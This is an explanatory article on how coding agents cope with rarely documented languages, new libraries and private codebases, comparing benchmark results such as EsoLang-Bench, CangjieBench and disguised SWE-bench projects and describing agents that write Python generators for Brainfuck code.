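# How well coding agents handle rarely documented tools and low-resource software ecosystems

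## What makes a tool, library or language unfamiliar to a coding agent

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model writes software, runs it, reads the results and makes corrections. The model is a neural network that learned to produce text, including code, from a very large collection of existing text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents. Programmers use them to do things such as fix a bug, add a feature or move an old program to a new system.

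Much of the code that these models learned from is written in Python and a few other languages and uses their popular libraries (packages of ready-made functions), while many other tools appear seldom or never. Most tests of coding agents also concentrate on these languages and libraries. But production systems often rely on in-house languages, proprietary configuration files and local tool conventions that public code lacks, as Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) note in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. How well an agent handles these depends partly on what the model already knows and partly on what the agent can find out while working.

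### The working cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists files or runs a test. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds, until the model returns a message with no tool request.

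Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what typically happens when a user types "fix the failing tests". Claude Code runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

A model that answers only once can't correct its code after seeing an error. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a small model to multiply every element of an array by a number using ndonnx, a Python library that first appeared in 2024. The model called the library's `multiply` function directly on the raw input, leaving out a conversion step, and the program stopped with the message that at least one input must be an `ndonnx.Array`. An agent would have found this exact description of the problem in its next prompt and could have added the missing line. The software developer Simon Willison treats code execution as the defining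 capability of working with coding agents, since without it nobody knows whether the output runs.

This cycle does not change the model itself. Whatever an agent works out about an unfamiliar tool exists only in the prompt and in any files it has saved. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. A new session starts without the old conversation, so the agent has to work the tool out again unless it or someone else saved notes.

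### Where an agent's knowledge comes from

An agent can get the information it needs from three sources. It may have remembered knowledge from training, which the literature usually calls parametric knowledge. It may read documents during the task, such as a manual, a library's source code, or a project file like the CLAUDE.md that Claude Code loads at the start of each session. Or it may run code and see what happens.

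A model's remembered knowledge of a tool can be missing or out of date. Documentation can be missing too, and a model can misuse the right page even when it is in the prompt, as in the ndonnx case, where the prompt included the description of the conversion function. Running code gives the most direct evidence, but only about the inputs the agent tried, and the program may still fail on others.

Experimenters separate the contributions of memory, documentation and running code by withholding some of them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave models the same tasks with no documentation and then with a full description of every function needed, and didn't let them run anything in either case. A low score in such a test reflects how well a model remembers or reads about a tool, but is little evidence of how an agent with a terminal would perform.

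### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

The language itself may be rare. MoonBit is a general-purpose language for cloud computing whose compiler became available in December 2024. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) counted about 400 public MoonBit repositories on GitHub in July 2025. An agent that has to write MoonBit needs to get the grammar and standard functions from somewhere other than memory. Resemblance to better-known languages helps but sometimes misleads. For example, what Python programmers call a list is an Array in MoonBit, and what they call an array is a FixedArray. Esoteric languages, which their inventors designed as puzzles or jokes, are even more unusual. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) test models on five of these unfamiliar languages, including Brainfuck, whose eight commands operate on a tape of memory cells.

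A private or new library often uses a common programming language but has an unfamiliar API. A private library is used by a single organisation, and its code and documentation are absent from public training data. Zhang and colleagues used two recent libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda, as stand-ins for private ones. ndonnx is probably easier for an agent than a real private library, because functions such as `asarray` and `where` share their names with functions in NumPy, one of the most popular Python libraries. A company's in-house payments library may offer no such hints.

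An interface can also be unfamiliar because it changed after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing published went into its training data. For years, `scipy.histogram` was a valid way to count values into bins in SciPy, a popular scientific library. SciPy's developers removed it and now direct users to `numpy.histogram`. In cases like this, the model knows plenty about the interface, but that knowledge is now wrong. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes of this general kind from Python libraries: 45 functions removed or marked for removal, 128 altered and 97 added.

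A model's training cutoff is approximate, so it can be unclear whether a tool came after it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that developers state with the models' own answers and with measured estimates. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date is January 2025, the model's answer was April 2024, and the measurement gave two dates, February 2023 and December 2024.

Finally, an agent can meet a familiar task in an unfamiliar setting. *Minions* describes the codebase in which the payments company Stripe runs its own coding agents. It has hundreds of millions of lines, mostly Ruby with an add-on type checker, and a vast number of homegrown libraries that are "natively unfamiliar to LLMs". One of the agents' jobs is repairing flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. This is a common programming task, but public code doesn't show how Stripe's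 own services and test infrastructure behave. Stripe therefore connects the agents to internal documentation and code search, and returns test failures to them. Each agent gets at most two rounds of the full test system because each round takes time and money.

A tool can be unfamiliar in one of these ways but not in others. The best models solve all 80 tasks in *EsoLang-Bench* in Python, including textbook exercises such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, so their failures in Brainfuck cannot come from not knowing the algorithm. Brainfuck's rarity may not be the only cause either, because its inventor deliberately made it awkward to use. SciPy, by contrast, is a famous library with an unfamiliar new version. A task may also not require the unfamiliar tool at all. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some of their models passed without any documentation by writing equivalent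 code instead of calling the library.

### How researchers measure rarity

The usual measure is the number of public repositories. The table gives the repository counts Giagnorio and colleagues collected in July 2025, along with ratios to Python calculated from those counts.

| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Times fewer than Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 1 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 1.1 |
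| R | 981,000 | 22 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 42 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 139 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 265 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 968 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 7,400 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 54,000 |

Researchers apply the label "low-resource" to languages from R to Racket, a range that spans a 44-fold difference. Giagnorio and colleagues call Gleam and MoonBit "no-resource".

A more direct measure is a language's share of a training corpus, which is available only where the developers published the corpus. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2024) reports that The Stack, the corpus used to train the StarCoder models, holds 64 gigabytes of Python, around 1 gigabyte of OCaml, and half a gigabyte of Racket and its relative Scheme together. Racket is about 130 times rarer than Python by this measure, but nearly a thousand times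 rarer by repositories. The measures agree better for Julia. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) cites 10,800 Julia samples and 3.2 million Python samples in CodeNet, a public collection, which is a ratio of about 300.

Small choices in counting also affect how rare a language appears. R has nearly twice as many repositories as Lua, but among those with more than ten stars (users' bookmarks), Lua is slightly ahead, 19,000 to 18,000. Sharma and Chopra counted topic tags, the labels that owners attach to their repositories, and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for the language Shakespeare. The Python figure is about a thirtieth of the repository count. They argue that tags undercount every language equally, so the ratios hold. This assumption is doubtful, because a hobbyist has more reason to label a Brainfuck project than a company has to label yet another Python script. The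 date of the count also matters, since only 7 of the MoonBit repositories existed before March 2024, the latest known training cutoff among the models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested.

More importantly, public counts leave out much of the data that AI developers train on. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a mix that includes private datasets and synthetic data generated by other models. The data company Labelbox, in *From dormant codebases to lasting value*, offers to buy the code of defunct startups to train and evaluate AI systems. Synthetic data can also target rare languages. Cassano and colleagues had a model translate Python functions into Racket, OCaml and three other languages, then kept the translations that passed tests. This produced tens of thousands of training examples that no repository count would include. Sharma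 and Chopra acknowledge that they cannot see the training data of closed models and must use public stand-ins. A thousandfold gap in public code between two languages still makes it likely that a model was trained on far less of one than the other, but a twofold gap is very weak evidence of this.

### Pass rates, hidden tests and contamination

Nearly all the evidence about coding agents is in the form of pass rates, the share of tasks that an agent or model solves. A program is graded by hidden tests, which the agent cannot read. If it could, it could write code that worked only for the inputs being tested. In most benchmarks, a program must pass every hidden test for the task to count as solved.

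For models that answer once, researchers usually report pass@k, the likelihood that at least one of k attempts passes. They estimate it by drawing a larger number of attempts, n, and counting the successes, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 5 of 20 attempts pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@3 is about 60%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three attempts is correct.

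Interactive agents need a different scoring rule. Sharma and colleagues let each agent run code locally as often as it liked and submit up to three times per problem. After each submission, the agent learned only how many of six hidden tests had passed. A 60% score under these conditions is not equivalent to a 60% pass@3.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 tasks from public Python projects, most of them bug fixes. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned.

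The same audit found contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the details of the original human fix, including the line numbers. Pass rates on public code reflect both contamination and familiarity, but contamination has a narrower effect. Memorising one repair in Django, a popular Python web framework, helps a model only with that repair, while knowing Django helps it on any Django project.

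Test designers respond by looking for code that models have not seen. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* contains 276 tasks from the private codebases of 18 startups. It also has tasks from public code whose licences make developers wary of training on it. Private code is a reasonable safeguard, but a weaker one because old startup code is bought and sold. It also doesn't guarantee sound tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, from an audit of the benchmark's public part, that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

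### Three views of what unfamiliarity costs

People disagree about how far a coding agent's excellent public scores carry over to a company's in-house libraries and configuration language. The answer matters to a company that runs on such tools and is deciding how much work to give the agent.

On the exposure view, an agent's competence with a tool depends mainly on how often the tool appeared in its training data. Sharma and Chopra explain the low scores on *EsoLang-Bench* this way. If so, the company should expect much worse results than published scores suggest, with the worst on the tools most specific to the company.

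Some people think a strong agent can learn an unfamiliar tool while using it, so rarity matters little once the agent can run code. If they are right, a company's choice of agent and a quick, safe way for the agent to run the company's software would matter more than how obscure its libraries are.

According to the training-effort view, coding agents are weak with rare tools because of what model developers chose to train for, and the weakness should shrink wherever someone trains a model on those tools. If so, a company with rarely documented software would need to find out whether anyone has trained the model on similar software, or consider paying for that training itself.

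## The view that competence follows exposure in training

A language model learns to program by predicting the next piece of text in existing programs and in the manuals, bug reports and forum answers about them. From millions of Python examples, it learns the grammar, the names of functions, the usual order of steps and the common mistakes. According to the exposure view, most of a coding agent's skill with a tool comes from seeing many such examples in training.

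Sharma and Chopra argue that rare languages are at a disadvantage in both stages of training. Little of the text that models first learn from is in these languages, and developers have no commercial reason to cover them in post-training, when they further train a model on selected tasks. They also think that examples in a prompt mostly bring out abilities that training has already produced, which would make a manual a poor substitute for exposure in training.

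Their test takes problems that models solve easily in Python, changes the language, and compares the scores.

### Five esoteric languages

The five languages in *EsoLang-Bench* look nothing like Python or like each other, although each can in principle express any program that Python can.

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged GitHub repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight punctuation marks that move along a row of memory cells and change their values | 2,028 | 6.2% |
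| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks, with nothing visible | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid, which the computer reads left, right, up or down | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters hold the values | 11 | 2.5% |

To print the letter A in Whitespace, a programmer writes its character code, 65, in binary, with spaces for zeros and tabs for ones. In the Shakespeare programming language, Romeo can give Juliet the value 72 and tell her "Speak your mind", which prints an H.

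One model's first attempt at adding two integers in Brainfuck was `,>,[<+>-]<.`. The first comma reads a character into a memory cell, `>` moves one cell to the right, and the second comma reads another character. The loop in brackets subtracts one from the second cell and adds one to the first until the second reaches zero. Then the program moves back and prints the first cell. But the cells hold character codes, so given the input `5 7`, the program adds the codes for "5" and the space after it, 53 and 32, and prints the letter U instead of 12. Although the task takes one short line in Python, a correct Brainfuck program has to skip the space, convert characters to numbers and back, handle minus signs, and produce answers as large as 1000 using cells that hold only 256 values.

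The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. Easy problems include adding two integers and reversing a string, and medium ones a simple cipher and the factorial function. Hard problems include counting prime numbers, and the extra-hard ones are classical algorithms such as counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. A program solves a problem only if its output matches exactly on all six tests.

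Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 with five prompting methods. Every prompt contained a guide to the language, typically 80 to 140 lines long. In the simplest method, the model read the guide and answered once. Another method added three solved programs. The other three let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results, which included each test's input and expected output. The model revised alone, with advice from a separate critic, or in a pipeline that split planning, coding and criticism.

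GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79 in each. The best result in an esoteric language was 9 out of 80, or 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it could see the test results. No model solved any problem above easy difficulty in any of the five esoteric languages by any method, even with eight independent attempts at each problem.

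Worked examples added very little. Sharma and Chopra report a gain of 0.8 percentage points, which matches the average change in each language's best score. Across all five models and all five languages, the number of solved problems rose from 26 to 31 out of 2,000, or 0.25 percentage points. The examples also carry the labels of benchmark problems, including "Hello World" and the addition of two integers, although Sharma and Chopra write that the examples give away no solutions. If the labels are right, the models could not reproduce the Whitespace examples they were shown, since every Whitespace score was zero.

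The kinds of mistakes varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that started running. Only 15–20% of its failures were compile errors, in which the interpreter rejects the code before running it, while 35–60% were logic errors, in which the program runs but prints the wrong answer. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts failed before running. In Whitespace, models kept adding visible characters, such as an introductory sentence, even when explicitly told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and Chopra conclude that models fail to learn the grammar of the rarest languages, while in the less rare ones they learn the grammar but make mistakes when translating the algorithm.

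The table supports this view only loosely. Befunge-98 has the best score of the five languages but fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace. Shakespeare is the rarest but scores higher than Whitespace and Unlambda. The rank correlation between repository count and best score is about 0.1, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Five languages are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but something other than rarity clearly affects the scores.

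The low scores may also reflect how hard these languages are to write. Sharma and Chopra give this as a reason themselves, and call it more important than the scarcity of training data. The 89-point gap between Python and Befunge-98 therefore has at least two causes. They reply that difficulty alone can't explain the scores, because AI systems have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found new algorithms, and because models do well in Rust, a less common but practical language. This reply is weak. Olympiad problems are hard to solve but easy to write down in a notation that models know well, whereas adding two numbers is a simple problem that is hard to write in Brainfuck. Rust is also both more common than Brainfuck and far more convenient. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a proper causal test would need an invented language of controlled difficulty and models that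 had seen different amounts of it in training.

### A practical language with little public code

Cangjie comes closer to separating the two causes. Huawei released this general-purpose language in 2024 for writing native applications on HarmonyOS, its operating system. Its classes, functions and loops are much like those of other modern languages. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CangjieBench. They translated 248 Python tasks into Cangjie by hand: 164 single functions from HumanEval, a widely used public test, and 84 complete classes from ClassEval. Two other members of the team reviewed each translation. The algorithms are familiar, so a model that fails probably has trouble with the language.

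The table gives pass rates for three of the six models when they worked from a description in words. The syntax sheet summarizes Cangjie's grammar in 2,146 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or a few pages of text.

| Help available | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| Syntax sheet | 50.4% | 40.7% | 33.9% |
| Passages retrieved from the documentation | 26.2% | 23.8% | 14.1% |
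| Retrieved code examples | 33.9% | 23.0% | 16.5% |
| Best agent, with documentation and compiler | 66.9% | 31.9% | 21.4% |

The first row shows what the exposure view predicts. GPT-5 can write these functions in Python, but it solved only 12 of the 248 tasks in Cangjie. Cheng and colleagues found that when the six models worked unaided, about 84% of their failures contained syntax from another language, such as a Python-style `if x > 0:` without the parentheses that Cangjie requires. Fewer than 1% were logic errors.

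Kimi-K2's lead in that row also fits the exposure view. GPT-5 scores higher when both models have the syntax sheet, so Kimi-K2 is probably not better at programming in general. It may have been trained on more Cangjie, but Cheng and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

Familiar languages also misled the models. In a second version of the tasks, the models received the Python solution and only had to translate it into Cangjie. With the syntax sheet in the prompt, GPT-5's score on the 164 functions fell from 64.0% to 44.5% when it also had the Python code. The share of its programs that compiled fell by almost the same amount, so it was copying Python habits that are invalid in Cangjie. When GPT-5 worked as an agent and could correct these errors, the Python solution raised its overall score from 66.9% to 77.0%.

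The second row fits the view much less well. A syntax sheet with a few pages of grammar raised GPT-5's score tenfold, with no further training. With the sheet and ten attempts per function, GPT-5 wrote at least one correct program for 96.3% of the functions. It could not have written those programs without the necessary skill. Sharma and Chopra also gave their models a guide, longer than many syntax sheets, but it helped very little. The difference suggests that a guide is enough when a new language resembles ones the model knows, and that much of the difficulty of Brainfuck and Whitespace comes from how unusual they are.

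Even with the sheet, 30% of the failures contained syntax from other languages, and about 35% involved library functions that do not exist or that the model called incorrectly. GPT-5, working as an agent, passed only 32.1% of the class-level tasks when given a description in words. Cheng and colleagues didn't run the same models on the Python originals, so it is unclear how many of these failures occurred because the classes are hard in any language.

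### How much of a familiar score is recall

The exposure view also implies that agents score well on popular software projects partly because they remember those particular projects, and so would score lower on a company's private code. Most of the research on this uses SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark that OpenAI audited.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a project's name and the text of a bug report, and asked which file needed changing, without showing them any code or a list of files. The models named a correct file in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with at most 53% of 245 similar tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. Liang and colleagues also removed functions from files and asked models to rewrite them without their specifications. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences the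 models wrote matched the original on SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

The 76% figure overstates how much the models remembered of individual tasks, because bug reports are full of clues. For example, the report for a task about `RidgeClassifierCV` in the machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a line that imports `linear_model`, the name of the folder that holds the code. Anyone who uses the library could make a good guess at the location. The gap between 76% and 53% is better evidence of memorised tasks, because the comparison projects are famous too. The 53% is evidence that models know more generally where things are in popular projects. That knowledge helps with daily work on NumPy but not with a private codebase.

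OpenAI tested directly for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details that were not in the prompt. All three models reproduced the original fixes or exact task wording for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, quoted a comment from the Astropy astronomy library word for word, along with the lines of code below it.

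OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django gained an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1. Exposure in training helped the model here, but it was remembering Django's history and not necessarily the benchmark's answer. A developer who had followed Django for years might have made the same guess.

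OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where its probes found fewer and milder cases of recall and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The leading score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to explain by memorised fixes alone. But the score isn't a clean measure of skill either, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the recommendation because so many of the tasks are faulty. If about 30% are broken, an agent that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so the best agents must also be passing a good number of broken ones.

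Factors other than exposure also separate solved tasks from unsolved ones. The failures examined in *BenchChecker* (2026) include 25 tasks whose fixes the models had not seen. None of their descriptions explicitly hinted at the solution. Fifteen of the fixes involved more than one file, whereas 49 of 61 successful repairs involved only one. A model may fail on unseen code because the task is large and poorly described, and such tasks are also common in familiar projects.

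### Disguising a familiar project

A cleaner way to measure the effect of familiarity is to keep the task the same and change its appearance. Researchers tried this with Python in 2023. Some made list positions start at one instead of zero, and others swapped the names of built-in functions. The models often kept writing ordinary Python. These results are now outdated because the models are several generations old and answered without running any code.

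In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did something similar to whole projects and tested agents on them. They first checked for recall by revealing each bug report to a model piece by piece. Every model they tested produced some task-specific detail that the prompt had not yet given in more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. These details included correct file names, which a model can guess. In more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests, which are much harder to guess.

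They then disguised the projects by renaming each project's own files, classes and functions throughout, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Python and outside libraries kept their usual names. Software between the agent and the project translated the names in both directions. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered the functions within the relevant files, and rewrote the code near each bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

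| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its drop is probably larger than it would be on the full set. Renaming caused most of the decline in scores. Renaming alone lowered GPT-5.1's score by 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report did not lower it.

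GPT-5.4-mini also took 76% more actions per task in the disguised projects, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash took more than twice as many. Over 80% of the extra actions were used to explore the project. In one Django task, an agent needed only 37 actions in the original project because the terms in the bug report led it straight to the right file. In the disguised version, it needed 217 to reach the same fix.

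The disguise could also lower scores by making the code harder to understand. The name `QuerySet` indicates roughly what the class does and `LedgerSuite` does not, so a newcomer with no memory of Django would also be slower. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects behind 110 bug reports written after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, and took only 8% more actions with it. If poor names were the main problem, the disguise should have lowered the solve rate here too. However, the check covers a single model, and 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had reduced the solve rate by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer.

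The agents' scores on the disguised projects were between 75% and 92% of their original scores. Taken at face value, this means familiarity with the project contributed between a twelfth and a quarter of what they solved. That is a substantial advantage, but most of their performance did not depend on it. The loss could be larger for a company with private libraries, because the disguised projects still used Python and well-known outside packages. It could also be smaller with the strongest current agents, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Of the agents they did test, DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the highest original score, explored the most and lost the least.

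### Whether a low score means a missing skill

Without help, models do much worse with languages they rarely saw in training, and part of their success with famous projects comes from having seen those projects before. Proponents of the exposure view also take the low scores as evidence that models lack the skill. This inference is harder to defend, because a programmer who couldn't run any code would also make many mistakes in Brainfuck.

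Sharma and Chopra can answer that three of their five methods returned test results. GPT-5.4 solved 6 of 400 problem-language combinations from the guide alone and 17 when it could use test results to revise its programs. The total stayed very low even though the model could read the expected outputs, and this is the best evidence that running code is a limited remedy. But the model could revise only five times, and it saw results only for complete programs on the six fixed tests. It could not run a three-character program to find out what a command does, or write a Python script to generate the Brainfuck.

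Sharma and Chopra also report no human baseline. One of the authors wrote correct solutions to most of the problems using only the guide and the interpreter. This shows that those problems can be solved from the information given, but not that a typical programmer would solve more than a few of them. Sharma and Chopra don't say how long the solutions took or how many times the author ran a draft before it worked. Being free to use an interpreter also gave the author much better working conditions than the models had. Sharma and Chopra, with their colleague Thorat, have since given coding agents similar freedom, which makes for a fairer test.

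The Cangjie results suggest how much such freedom can help in a more ordinary language. GPT-5 scored 4.8% with no help and 66.9% as an agent that could read the documentation and run the compiler. The weaker models gained far less from the same tools. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder did worse as agents with access to the full documentation than they did in a single attempt with the syntax sheet. The models had all seen about equally little Cangjie in training, so exposure can't explain why only GPT-5 could make up for the lack of it.

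## The view that strong agents work out unfamiliar interfaces during the task

According to the in-session view, a strong coding agent can learn to use unfamiliar tools within a single task, much as programmers do when they join a company. New hires usually don't know the company's internal tools, but they read whatever documentation exists, try things and see what breaks, and before long they can do useful work.

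In *Fast and Hard Code*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) takes a strong version of this view, writing that "the act of familiarizing yourself with a language no longer matters". Ronacher, who has written Rust for years, now sees Rust programs from people who might not have chosen the language before. He also mentions Cloudflare and Vercel products written in Zig, a less common language, and developers who have started working on custom network drivers and very old computers.

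He offers no measurements, and finished projects attract more attention than abandoned ones. His point is also largely that people can now leave a language to an agent without learning it themselves. Rust has plenty of public code, so an agent could do well in it using only what it learned in training. Testing whether agents work out unfamiliar interfaces during a task requires languages they have rarely seen and the freedom to experiment.

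### Six agents and four esoteric languages

Sharma and colleagues ran such a test in June 2026, using the 80 problems from *EsoLang-Bench* and four of its five languages. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. They tested six agents. Three were Anthropic models in Claude Code: Opus 4.6, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and the smallest, Haiku 4.5. Two were OpenAI models in Codex: GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, and GPT-5.4 mini. The sixth was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode, a harness that works with models from many developers.

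Each agent attempted all 80 problems in one language in a fixed order during a single session. Its files persisted between problems, so it could reuse functions it had written earlier. It could run code locally without limit but had only three submissions per problem.

The agents also had a short reference card for each language. The Brainfuck card listed all eight commands, gave patterns for clearing and copying a memory cell, and warned that numbers arrive as characters. The model that printed U instead of 12 in the earlier study had failed to account for this. The test therefore measures how well agents use a rare language when they have a full description of it.

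The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
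| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. Its best score in any language was 11.2% in *EsoLang-Bench*, where it couldn't experiment. Some of the gain may come from the reasoning setting, but the low score in the earlier test did not mean the model was incapable of the task.

Kimi K2.5 was also tested in both studies and gained far less, so being able to run code was not enough for the weaker agents. It solved 25 problems in Whitespace, where no model had previously solved any, but only two to five in each of the other languages.

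The scores also don't follow rarity. The six agents' average score was lowest in Brainfuck, at 35%, although Brainfuck has many more tagged repositories than the other three languages combined. Shakespeare, the rarest, averaged 48%, and Whitespace averaged 84%. A more plausible explanation is that some of the languages are more convenient to program in. Whitespace has single instructions for reading, printing, multiplying and dividing whole numbers, while a Brainfuck programmer has to build all of these from increments and loops.

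The choice of harness made little difference. When Sharma and colleagues reran the two strongest agents in OpenCode on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, each solved one or two fewer problems out of 80.

### Writing a program that writes the program

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, rather than writing the code themselves. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming.

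The letter A has character code 65. A Brainfuck programmer could write 65 plus signs and then a full stop, which prints the current cell. A loop is shorter, because 65 = 8 × 8 + 1:

`++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`

The first eight plus signs set the first cell to 8. The loop in brackets then runs eight times, and each time it adds 8 to the second cell and subtracts 1 from the first. This leaves 64 in the second cell. The program moves there, adds 1 and prints A.

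The following Python function produces the same code for any character:

```python
def show(character):
    eights, rest = divmod(ord(character), 8)
    return "+"*8 + "[>" + "+"*eights + "<-]>" + "+"*rest + ".[-]<"
```

`ord` looks up the character code, and `divmod` returns the quotient and remainder when that code is divided by 8. For A, these are 8 and 1, so the output starts with the 24 characters above. The last four symbols, `[-]<`, clear the second cell and return to the first, so the code for another letter can follow. To print a paragraph, the agent only has to call the function once for each character. Writing the program by hand would take a separate calculation for each letter, and each one could introduce an error.

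Printing fixed text is easy, however. Most of the benchmark problems involve reading numbers, calculating with them and printing the result, and the main difficulty is keeping track of the cells. A Brainfuck program refers to a cell only by moving to it, so the programmer must always know where the pointer is. A generator can keep track of this automatically:

```python
cells = {"total": 0, "carry": 1, "digit": 2}
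here = 0

def go(name):
    global here
    steps = cells[name] - here
    here = cells[name]
    return ">"*steps + "<"*-steps
```

Python turns a negative number of repetitions into an empty string, so `go` returns only the arrows it needs. The expression `go("digit") + "+" + go("total") + "-"` produces `>>+<<-`. If the agent later needs a cell for the minus sign right after `total`, it adds the name to the first line, moves the other two along by one, and reruns the generator, which now produces `>>>+<<<-`. In a handwritten program, it would have to find and correct every group of arrows that crosses the new cell.

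The agents' own generators had named functions for much larger operations. Because a Brainfuck cell can't hold a large number, the agents kept each decimal digit in its own cell and wrote functions for arithmetic on the digits. Once they had a working function for printing decimal numbers, they could reuse it for every later problem that needed it.

Opus 4.6 switched to this method during one of the easy Brainfuck problems. It first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which the instructions had not suggested. The generator produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed all six tests.

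### Taking the generators away

To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98, but their scores in Whitespace and Shakespeare hardly changed.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the generators. To enforce the ban, Sharma and colleagues also removed the agents' access to the shell. The agents could still run their programs in the interpreter, but they could no longer run other commands or scripts, such as a Python script that tried 50 inputs and compared the answers. The stable scores in Whitespace and Shakespeare suggest that losing the shell did little harm by itself, although long Brainfuck programs probably need more testing than short Shakespeare ones.

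The Whitespace result is also puzzling because it conflicts with an appendix to the study, which says only a generator script can reliably produce Whitespace programs, since ordinary editing tools corrupt invisible characters. If that were true, the ban should have been disastrous for Whitespace, but the strongest agents evidently managed to write the invisible code directly.

Even without generators, the agents solved 27 and 29 problems, far more than the five that the best model had solved in Brainfuck in *EsoLang-Bench*. They wrote every symbol themselves, but they could test small pieces and retry without limit. These results support the view that agents work out unfamiliar interfaces during the task more directly than the scores with generators do, because the agents could not do the work in Python instead.

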